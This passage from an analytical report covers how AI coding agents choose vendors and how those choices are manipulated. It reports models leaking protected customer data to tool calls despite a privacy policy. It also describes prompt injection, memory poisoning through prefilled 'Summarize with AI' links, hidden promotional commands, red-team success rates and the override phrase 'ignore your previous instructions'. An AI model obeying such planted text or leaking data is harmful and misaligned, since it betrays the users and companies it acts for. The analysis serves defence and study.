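Hardly anyone does. Linehan, in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, studied 137,210 domains whose owners use traffic software from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of making websites rank higher in search results. In May 2026, 28% of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests that month. The other 3%, about 1,100 domains, received roughly 22,000 requests:

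| Who requested the file | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| SEO audit tools | 21.7% |
| AI agents and services built for them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers that collect AI training data | 5.3% |
| AI assistants and AI search engines | 3.6% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers | 13.1% |
| Tools that check or study llms.txt and readiness for AI | 12.1% |
| Tools that record which technology a site uses | 11.6% |
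| People | 4% |
| Programs that make link previews | 2.9% |

Claude Code requested llms.txt more often than any AI search engine or assistant did. No AI program requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist, which suggests that agents open the file only when a link or an instruction leads them to it. A request doesn't prove that a model used what it received.

### Whether it helps a vendor

*Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* (Deda, 2025) examined whether an llms.txt file affects how often AI systems cite a website. Deda, who works for SE Ranking, another SEO company, studied nearly 300,000 domains, about 10% of which had the file. Deda trained a statistical model to predict how often AI answers cited each domain, using several facts about the domain, including whether it had the file. The model's predictions improved when Deda removed the llms.txt information, and a separate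 statistical test also found no link between the file and citations.

A simple explanation, given Linehan's later figures, is that nobody opens the file, so it can't lead to a citation. But Deda's study covered websites in general. The file could still help the small group of developer sites that coding agents visit, and an average over 300,000 domains would hide that effect. An answer can also cite a vendor's page and recommend a competitor, so being cited doesn't mean being selected.

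John Mueller, who advises website owners at Google, had dismissed the file on Reddit. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says LLMs.Txt Comparable To Keywords Meta Tag*, he wrote that no AI service had said it used llms.txt, and that server logs showed they didn't even check for it. He compared it to the keywords meta tag, a hidden list of words that once told search engines what a page was about. Search engines stopped relying on the tag because site owners could write anything in it. Mueller argued that llms.txt also contains only the owner's claims, so an AI system has to check the site anyway and might as well start there.

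Search Engine Land's *No, llms.txt is not the 'new meta keywords'* replies that the file is no easier to abuse than most existing SEO practices. Mueller's remark about server logs is out of date, since Linehan found requests for the file from Claude Code and OpenAI's training crawler. In 2026 Mueller still called the benefits "purely speculative for now", TechWyse reports. But according to Linehan, he also told a questioner that the file might be a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read developer documentation.

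Mueller's comparison is convincing when an agent is still choosing between vendors, because a vendor's summary of itself is weak evidence, but it is less convincing after the agent has chosen. An agent that already uses Stripe and needs the page about refunds can reasonably trust Stripe's list of its own pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish llms.txt files for their developer documentation, probably for this use. A vendor loses little by publishing the file, but has no good reason to expect more customers from it.

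### Whether any of the changes win selections

A proper test of a change would let agents choose between two versions of a product, with and without the change, and count how often they pick each. The experiments on tool descriptions tested wording this way, but none of the studies here did the same for plain-text documentation, command-line programs or official skills.

The market gives only weak evidence of whether these changes lead agents to choose a product. Stripe has made nearly all of them, and agents nearly always pick it for payments. But Stripe was popular with developers long before they had agents, so the changes may not explain its lead. Netlify's chief executive, Matt Biilmann, published an essay on agent experience in January 2025 and reorganised the company around the idea, according to No Hacks' *Every Website Already Has an Agent Experience and Most Are Bad*. Thirteen months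 later, in Amplifying's test, Claude Code never made Netlify its first choice for hosting. Netlify has since opened a separate website for agents, netlify.ai, but the test was too early to measure its effect.

Vendors may also be improving pages that agents seldom read. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 cases in which an agent searched, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md made up 35.4% of these, the agents' own working notes 25.1%, and API references 1.3%. The study covered only files inside the project, so it leaves out vendors' websites, where Stripe reports heavy agent traffic. Still, the figures suggest that a sentence in a company's instruction file helps a vendor more than a better reference page does. Mastykarz, a Microsoft researcher, adds that 1.3% may be the right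 share, because an agent that already knows a stable API doesn't need to look it up.

### Defaults that reinforce themselves

If agents work best with products that are common in their training data, popular products could become harder to displace. Developers would choose them because agents handle them well, and the code those developers publish would give the next models even more examples to train on. Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, in which those who have much receive more.

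Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested the first part of this loop. They asked five models to solve 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, solved 80% in Python on the first attempt but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two much rarer languages. They then had coding agents build 17 small applications, such as a ticket-booking system, with six combinations of frameworks. The only help the agents got was having error messages pasted back into the chat. With established combinations such as React and Express, the agents usually finished within three attempts. With SolidJS and Actix, a newer pair, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

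Gu and colleagues did not observe the rest of the loop, in which developers switch products and their code then affects later models. Popularity also explains only part of the results. The agents did well with Django but also did badly with Svelte and FastAPI, which each have about as many GitHub stars. Django is older, so more public code may use it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer agents may have weakened the effect. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports excellent results with tools he had only just written. He starts by telling the agent to run each tool's help command, which prints its instructions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that people who adopted Claude Code tried more programming languages. Before adoption they averaged 0.9 languages a month, and in the month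 of adoption they used about 2.5 more. The increase shrank to 0.7 two months later and towards zero within the year. Part of the initial jump is an artefact, because the commit used to identify someone as an adopter often introduced a new language itself.

### Newcomers

Willison and the SharePoint team both told an agent to use a new program, but only Willison's agent did. Willison gave the exact commands and made the agent read the instructions first. His tools also have unusual names, such as Showboat. Microsoft thinks a name like "the new CLI" is a handicap, because a model takes it as a description of the older program it already knows. Microsoft recommends distinctive names like Vite or Bun.

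In both cases, though, a person named the product. An agent that can learn a new product in a minute may still never propose it, and most new companies can't rely on customers to ask for them by name. Waiting for the next model may not help either, since Mastykarz reports that some newer models did worse with recent technologies than the models they replaced. A new vendor's chances therefore depend partly on how an agent searches. Codex searches the web far more often than Claude Code, so it is more likely to find a new vendor.

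Treybig sees an opening for newcomers in software that no person looks at, such as the code behind an app that a customer builds on Lovable by describing it. GitHub is hard to displace among human teams because engineers know it and other products connect to it, but those advantages mean little to an agent working inside Lovable. Pierre, a startup that spent years trying to compete with GitHub for human users, now sells code storage for agents. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) counts four companies that raised that sum this year for similar ideas, such as search and communication services for agents.

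### Free software and generated code

Agents can also hurt a product they choose often. Tailwind CSS is a free package for styling web pages, and its downloads keep rising. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Tailwind's creator that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. An agent that reads Stripe's documentation may bring in a paying customer, but a free package often earns money only when a person visits its website and notices what else is for sale. Tailwind's figures don't show how much of the drop in revenue was caused by the drop in visits.

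Koren and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. In it, the average benefit U that a user gets from free packages is

$$U = \bar{q}\,u\,m^{1/\sigma}$$

Here q̄ is the packages' average quality, u is how easy they are to use, m is how many there are, and σ is how readily one can replace another. Agents raise u. But if maintainers earn only from people who deal with them directly, agents also reduce maintainers' income, so fewer developers release packages and m falls. If σ is 2 and the number of packages halves, the benefit falls by 29%, and packages would have to become 41% easier to use to make up for it.

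In the model, the losses eventually outweigh the gains, and average quality falls too. This result depends on the assumption that users switch to agents quickly as agents improve. It reverses if only professional developers use agents, because agents then make packages easier to write without cutting maintainers' income. The result applies to one way of earning money, and maintainers who find another could avoid it.

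Vendors of simple products face a more direct threat, because an agent can write a replacement. SEP's developers would still use outside code for login, cryptography and database drivers, but they are less sure about simpler libraries. Agents, however, often write their own login code. A vendor of login services therefore has to persuade developers, and now agents too, that home-made code is a risk.

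### Brand and visual design

Treybig argues that dashboards and visual design stop mattering when the only user is an agent. That seems right for code that no person sees. With other software, people still read the bills, investigate outages and decide whether to renew, and Netlify kept its original website for them.

Brand still matters when the customer is an agent, but its role changes. A logo has no effect on an agent that reads text, but a model will have learned a distinctive name that appears in thousands of tutorials. Companies that became well known before agents arrived therefore keep an advantage that a newcomer can't match with better design.

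### Fitness for agents as a tie-breaker

SEP treats suitability for agents only as a tie-breaker. One of its engineers, Andrew Dunlap, imagines having to tell a client that the software lacks a feature because the team chose a library for how well AI works with it. SEP also advises teams not to give up a framework they know well for a small gain in an agent's speed. It expects the gap between popular and obscure products to shrink as models improve.

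This is good advice for a person choosing, but ties are common. Several login services would probably suit an ordinary web app. If every team breaks that tie in favour of the service most familiar to its agent, the same vendor will be chosen each time. An agent choosing alone may ignore SEP's order and start with a familiar product. A team can ask for the right order in its rule file by listing what the product must do and telling the agent to compare at least two qualifying products before installing one.

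## Why prompt injection works on agents that buy

When Microsoft's researchers added a warning to SharePoint's documentation, the agent changed its plan in all five runs. Developers want agents to adapt to what they read, but this also lets a stranger's web page change what an agent does, because models can't reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

### One sequence of tokens

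A language model reads text as a single sequence of tokens. Before each step, the program around the model turns the whole context into such a sequence, with markers to show where each part begins. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the tokens in the context and x<sub>n+1</sub> is the next one. The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. If the new tokens form a command, such as one that installs a package, the program can run it. The formula has no term for who wrote each token, so a sentence from the manager and one from a vendor's blog enter the calculation in the same way.

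The markers are tokens too, and they affect the model only because of its training. Developers train models on examples in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks a web page. A trained model will usually disregard a line on a web page such as "ignore your previous instructions". But this is only a learned tendency, and it can fail when an attack looks different from the training examples.

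An agent can't avoid prompt injection by ignoring every instruction it finds on a web page. To connect a login service, it has to follow the vendor's set-up guide, which is mostly instructions to run commands and copy keys. A malicious guide can look the same. The model has to judge whether the manager would want each step, using a context that also contains the attacker's text.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

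Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, long before language models. SQL is the language websites use to send commands to many databases. Suppose a website looks up customers with commands like "find the row where the name is 'Ann'", where Ann is whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can instead type a closing quotation mark followed by another command. Nothing marks where the website's command was meant to end, so the database may run the visitor's command and reveal the whole customer list.

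Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot for a customer's name, and supplies the name separately. The database never treats what is in the slot as part of the command. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate for interview. A database handles commands and data differently, but inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Putting the CV in a separate slot would not help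 much, because the model's answer still has to depend on what the CV says.

Developers can train models to rank instructions above outside text, or they can mark that text as data. David C describes both as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and concludes that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI admitted the same possibility in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

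David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own permissions for them. Anyone whose text a coding agent reads could trick it in this way into misusing the company access keys it holds. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks companies using language models have to limit the damage instead.

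SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers described the indirect form in 2023. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their software.

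This argument applies to what happens inside the model. Software outside it can still enforce a boundary, as AgentCore does when it checks each payment against a spending limit. The argument also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A learned tendency might fail once in ten attempts or once in a million, and finding the rate requires testing.

### Buying agents read text by people who want the sale

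Any agent that reads strangers' text is open to injection, including one that only summarises email. Several features of buying make the problem worse.

A coding agent may need only the company's own code to fix a bug, but to compare login services it needs prices, usage limits and set-up steps, which come mostly from the vendors. Each vendor gains if the agent picks its product. Vendors can also predict what agents will look for, such as a login service for a Next.js app, and write a page to match.

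But agents often choose without reading any of these pages. Claude Code didn't search the web in most of Armature's sessions, and a company can restrict its agents to vendors it has approved. Most vendors also have too much to lose from attacking their own customers. Promotional instructions were very rare in the llms.txt files that Common Crawl examined, though vendors have little reason to put them in files that few agents read.

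Most pages an agent reads are probably free of attacks. But even an agent that picks a vendor from memory reads the package's instructions and set-up guide afterwards. If it searches, it may also read reviews and forum answers, which anyone can write. An approved list protects the choice of vendor, but the agent can still encounter attacks in what it reads while carrying out that choice.

### A biased claim need not look like a command

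Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an email with a hidden instruction for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user only asked for a summary, so a model or a filter may notice that the instruction is out of place. A buying agent, however, is supposed to weigh claims about products. If a vendor's page describes its login service as the only one suitable for customer data, that claim is relevant to the task even if it is false. Wang's experiments showed that praise can sway a model without containing any instructions.

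False claims can also make an agent reveal private data. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models on the ordinary task of preparing a product offer for a customer. Each model received an invented customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. It also received a note, like one a vendor might attach to its API, that presented these details as required. The note left the task unchanged, so a user who saw only the finished offer might not notice a problem.

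The researchers ran 120 sessions, varying the pressure in the note and the strictness of the privacy policy. The policy prohibited using the details for this purpose in 90 sessions, and the models still put protected details into the tool call in 40 of those. The strictest policy reduced this to eight of 30 sessions, all with Claude models and none with DeepSeek models. The study was small and no data left the researchers' computer, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real use. But a vendor could use the same method to get customer data that its service doesn't need.

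By the definition used here, plain praise is advertising, not prompt injection, because it gives the model no instructions. False claims also give no instructions, and could be called advertising or, at worst, fraud. A note that lists required fields is harder to classify. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands can miss a false claim, and the agent then has to check the claim against other sources.

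### Advertising misleads people too

Human buyers also believe advertisements, and some send their passwords to criminals who write convincing emails. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now compares prompt injection to social engineering, the practice of tricking employees into helping an attacker. A developer in a hurry may be easier to fool than a coding agent that reads all the documentation. The tests described below included no human buyers, so they can't show whether people or agents are more gullible.

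People have some advantages over AI agents. A developer who finds a line on a vendor's page telling AI agents to send the vendor their access keys knows that their manager didn't write it, while a model has to infer this and can get it wrong. Attackers can also hide text from people in places where a model will read it. Expensive purchases normally involve many people, so one person may question a claim that another believed.

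These advantages are smaller for everyday choices. A developer who copies an installation command from a web page without reading it can install the same malicious package that an agent would. Having an agent choose a free library may not add much risk if one person would otherwise have chosen it alone in ten minutes. The risk grows when the agent replaces a security review, or when it can do more than the developer would have done without being asked.

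### Keys, money and the power to run code

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who steers a model can use any tool the model has. The damage therefore depends on how much the manager has delegated to the agent. An agent that can install packages can run an attacker's code on the developer's computer, because some packages run code during installation.

An agent that opens accounts can leak the access keys, and one that makes payments can waste the company's money. Anthropic considers any agent exposed to prompt injection if it can both read private data and act for the user.

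A company can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent less power. It can supply test keys so that the agent has no live keys to leak, enforce limits outside the model, and require a person to confirm each payment. This is the strongest reply to the argument that buying agents are especially exposed, because the company sets the agent's permissions even though it can't control what strangers write.

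Controls designed for purchases often don't cover free packages. Removing an agent's permissions also reduces the time saved by delegating to it. For example, if the agent can't open a test account, a developer has to do it.

### One text can reach many buyers

An attacker doesn't need to know which agents will read an injected instruction. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its hidden instruction. A web page or package description is even easier to spread, because the attacker publishes it once and agents find it themselves. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of following the instruction, the attacker will compromise one agent on average.

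Many agents that buy software run the same model and so share its weaknesses. A trick that fools one may fool many others, although their projects and instructions differ. The same trick is less likely to work on many human developers, who vary in their knowledge and habits.

An attack that works on one model may not work on another. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but not on any closed model. But Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition behind that study, has since selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models to use in a benchmark. Defenders can also see a public page, and a developer who fixes a model can protect all of its users at once. But someone has to notice the attack first, so the fix doesn't protect the first buyers who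 read the page.

### How small risks add up

A low success rate can still be a serious problem for an agent that reads a lot. If each hostile page succeeds with probability p, and each page's success is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a company's agents read 100 hostile pages and each page has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Making the model ten times more robust, so that each page has only a 0.1% chance, cuts that risk to about 10%. It would then take 1,000 hostile pages to bring the risk back to 63%.

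This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many hostile pages a typical company's agents read. It also assumes that each page succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is unrealistic. If all 100 pages contain the same text and the model responds to it the same way every time, they either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second case there is a 1% chance of 100 successes and a 99% chance of none.

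Repeated attempts can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success, even when they help less than independent attempts would. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an Anthropic model from February 2026, in tasks that used a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some of the tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so extra attempts often failed on the hard ones.

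### Success rates for 2026 models

The largest of these tests to use human attackers was Gray Swan's competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in coding, tool use and computer use, and that 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors.

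Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into the benchmark, and Anthropic published results for newer models in September 2026. Some of the 37 scenarios involved stealing data or making payments the user didn't want. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
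| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes the results more credible than a claim from Anthropic alone. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks that used a graphical interface, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

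Those coding results are much worse when the attacker can adapt. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from earlier attempts. Its newest version trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. The last two columns give results with Anthropic's detectors for injected text switched on. All the models used step-by-step reasoning.

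| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios with at least one success, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

In the Fable 5.1 test, Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity content sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded only on those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter determined which attacks reached it. Customers use the whole system, so they are still exposed to attacks that work on Opus 4.8.

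Anthropic calls this test very permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and they risk being detected if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to expect a 57% success rate in practice. But an attacker can subscribe to the same coding agent and practise in private before publishing a page. The attacker won't know the company's exact project, but many new projects use the same popular frameworks.

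Agents that use a browser resisted prompt injection better. In 110 browser scenarios, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with them. The attackers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks designed for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, published in August 2026, show that a model is much harder to protect from outside text than from its own user. Direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

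Newer models generally resist prompt injection better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Cheaper models are improving too, which matters to companies that use them to read large numbers of pages. Pogorelec (2026) reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's more recent Fable 5.2, including its injection tests.

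New releases don't always resist prompt injection better, however. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. More capable models are not always more robust either. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade's attacks better than Opus 5 did.

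### What the tests leave out

A benchmark score depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. The Decoder reports that in July 2026, Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September its rate was 4.8%, but the reported results then included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The September test also allowed requests to pass to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

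A company's risk of a breach depends not only on these rates but also on how often its agents read hostile text, what permissions they have and whether anyone notices an attack in time. A company whose agents read thousands of unfamiliar pages could therefore be at greater risk with a very good model than a company with a mediocre model whose agents read only internal documentation.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether an agent buys the right product. Gray Swan's benchmark counts irreversible harm, such as stolen data, deleted files and unwanted payments. If a false claim on a vendor's page leads the agent to buy a worse login service within the manager's budget, such a test would probably not record an attack.

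## Promotion written as instructions to agents

A vendor that wants agents to choose its product can write instructions for the agents that read its pages, without stealing anything or breaking into any system. Some vendors do this openly to help developers who already use their products, while others hide the instructions from the people they affect.

### Stripe's instruction block

The llms.txt file for Stripe's documentation contains a section headed "Instructions for Large Language Model Agents". In the September 2026 version, Stripe tells agents to build payments on the Checkout Sessions API and to "never recommend the Charges API", an older interface. If a user asks for the Charges API, the agent should advise moving to the newer one. Stripe also tells agents to use the latest version of its code unless the user specifies otherwise.

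These instructions solve a real problem. GJ, a co-founder of the API company Apideck, writes in *Stripe's llms.txt has an instructions section* that the Charges API still works and that models learned it from years of old forum answers. The section is both a prompt and documentation, like any set-up guide, though GJ calls it only a prompt.

The section ranks only Stripe's own interfaces and names no competitor. It mentions other payment companies only once, to help users who are moving stored card numbers to Stripe. Elsewhere in the file, Stripe links to a guide for using its payment form with another company's payment service.

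Stripe's interests and the developer's can still differ. Stripe tells agents to recommend its Billing product for subscriptions, and it charges separately for that product. An agent that follows this advice may add a cost that the developer never considered.

Stripe openly points to the file in the footer of its documentation pages, with the line "LLM? Read llms.txt." But its guide to building with language models describes the file only as a way for agents to find plain-text pages, so a developer who reads the guide wouldn't learn about the preferences from it.

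Vendors have a practical reason to write commands instead of hints. Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* describes about a dozen experiments from early 2026 on getting agents to use Stripe correctly. Agents almost never opened the files of advice that Stripe put inside its packages. They also ignored warnings added to its servers' replies and took only the data they needed. Explicit instructions in the agent's context worked, and so did error messages that stopped the agent from continuing. Stripe doesn't give success rates for most of these tests, and the tests concern how agents use Stripe after someone has chosen it.

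### If the block named a competitor

If Stripe added the line "never recommend PayPal" to the same file, the agent would load it into its context in the same way as the line about the Charges API. A filter that removed every command from a vendor would remove both lines, and agents would go back to using the outdated interface.

The effect would depend on when the agent read the file. If the developer had already asked for Stripe, the line would matter little, though the agent might not mention that some customers prefer to pay with PayPal. If the agent was still comparing payment companies, one of them would be telling it to reject another, and the developer would think the comparison had been fair.

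Stripe would gain little from such a line, because agents already pick it for most payment jobs and rarely open llms.txt before choosing. A newer vendor with few recommendations would have more to gain.

Some instructions to agents name competing products. Bun, the JavaScript program that Anthropic bought, can add a rule file to a new project. The file tells agents to use Bun instead of Node.js, Bun's own test program instead of Jest or Vitest, and not to use the web framework Express. A developer who starts a Bun project has chosen Bun over Node.js, but may not have decided against Vitest or Express. Most developers would probably accept these defaults, and anyone can read or edit the file.

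Other products write in their customers' rule files too. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the agent instructions of 5,998 popular GitHub projects. In 93 of them (1.6%), a framework or tool had inserted its own block of text. Next.js accounted for 44 of these. Its block is not promotional and gives the model a useful warning that the framework may have changed since the model was trained.

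A rule file is an attractive place for promotion because agents load it in every session and treat its contents as the team's own instructions. A promotional line could also go unnoticed there. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions in these files come without a reason, so a vendor's "use this database" would look just like a colleague's decision.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

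Many AI assistants save facts and preferences in a memory that they use in later conversations. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save an instruction or claim that its user didn't choose to save. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were doing this to promote themselves, and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

This kind of promotion usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, and the link's address contains a prompt. Clicking the button opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in, and the assistant acts on it. The prompt contains a request for the summary the person wanted, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant does so, the company's claim can influence conversations weeks later.

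Models are trained to give a user's instructions priority over those on a web page. This method gets around that training because the company's text arrives as the user's own message. The user sends it, probably without reading it.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The count covers only links in email, so it probably misses many buttons that exist only on websites. All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and software, and one sold security products. A free npm package called CiteMET provides ready-made code for the buttons, so other companies need little skill to add them.

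Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who asks an assistant to research cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictitious company, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a summary button on a blog post, and a prompt hidden in the button had told the assistant that Relecloud was the best provider for large companies.

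Most of the real prompts Microsoft published are milder, and ask the assistant to remember a website as a source to cite, not as the best product to buy. Two come closer to the Relecloud example. An event-planning service wanted the assistant to remember it as the "universal lead platform", and a sales software company inserted a whole advertisement. A contract worth millions would also normally get more scrutiny than a $20 subscription one person chooses alone.

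Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts changed a later recommendation, and it gives no figures for how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant saved the text. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks on Copilot no longer worked. The study therefore shows that companies are trying to influence assistants, but not that they succeed. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells the email security product it recommends for finding these links.

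A successful attack on a chat assistant doesn't automatically affect a separate coding agent, which may not share the assistant's memory. The attack could still affect the project if the finance chief passes on the assistant's recommendation and a developer adds it to the rule file.

### What planted text does to a recommendation

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) measures the effect of instructions planted in documents rather than in memory. Paeng gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. Four documents covered the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng changed only one of them. One version added persuasive text, such as an emotional story and an invented claim to be number one. Another added a hidden command to recommend the product. A third added both and made the document about three times as long. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds ranked in the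 top two.

| Model | Original document | Persuasion | Command | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The command more than doubled how often GPT-4o mini recommended the product but made Sonnet and Opus much less likely to recommend it. Three newer GPT models, including GPT-5.4, also recommended it more often with the command. Persuasion without a command increased recommendations from all four models in the table, although the increases for GPT-4o mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance.

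A false claim can distort an agent's choice more than a command does. With Sonnet, invented praise raised the product's share by 44 points, while the command lowered it by 18. The line between persuasion and injection therefore doesn't separate harmless text from harmful text.

Paeng attributes the drop to Claude's safety training, but Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It also tested earbuds instead of software, and each model received all 40 documents at once instead of searching for them. A vendor still takes a risk by writing commands, because it can't know which model will read them.

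Planted text can also work in the short previews that appear in search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), researchers planted about 13 words in these previews. Three research agents then mentioned the target in 20% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent and on how widely the researchers had planted the text. A mention puts a product on the list of options, even if the agent doesn't recommend it. Moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements have said people are already trying such attacks there.

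On ordinary websites, commands that promote something are rare and mostly fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other databases and found about 15,300 planted instructions, of which 1,040 promoted content or a product. When 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions, they followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials if given the page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% if given the page with its structure intact. Structure probably helps because it shows the model that a sentence comes from, say, a hidden comment and not from the main text.

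### Four tests for the boundary

Four questions help separate honest documentation from manipulation. Can the user see the text? Does it give the agent information or commands? Does it concern the vendor's own product or the choice between vendors? Does it persist after the task?

| Text | Visible to the user | Informs or commands | Subject | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's instruction block | Yes, on a public page | Commands | Stripe's own interfaces | No, unless the agent saves it |
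| The same block with a line against PayPal | Yes, on a public page | Commands | The choice between vendors | No, unless the agent saves it |
| "Summarize with AI" link | Only in the link's address or the prompt | Commands | Which company to trust or recommend | Yes, until someone deletes it |
| Ordinary search optimisation | Usually | Informs | Usually the vendor's own product | No |

Ordinary search optimisation includes clear headings, accurate descriptions and pages that answer common questions. Stripe's *How to prepare for agentic commerce* gives merchants similar advice for agents, such as publishing an llms.txt file with their main products and return policies. Stripe praises its own products heavily in its marketing file, for example by describing the users of one product as the world's most successful platforms, but a reader can discount that as advertising.

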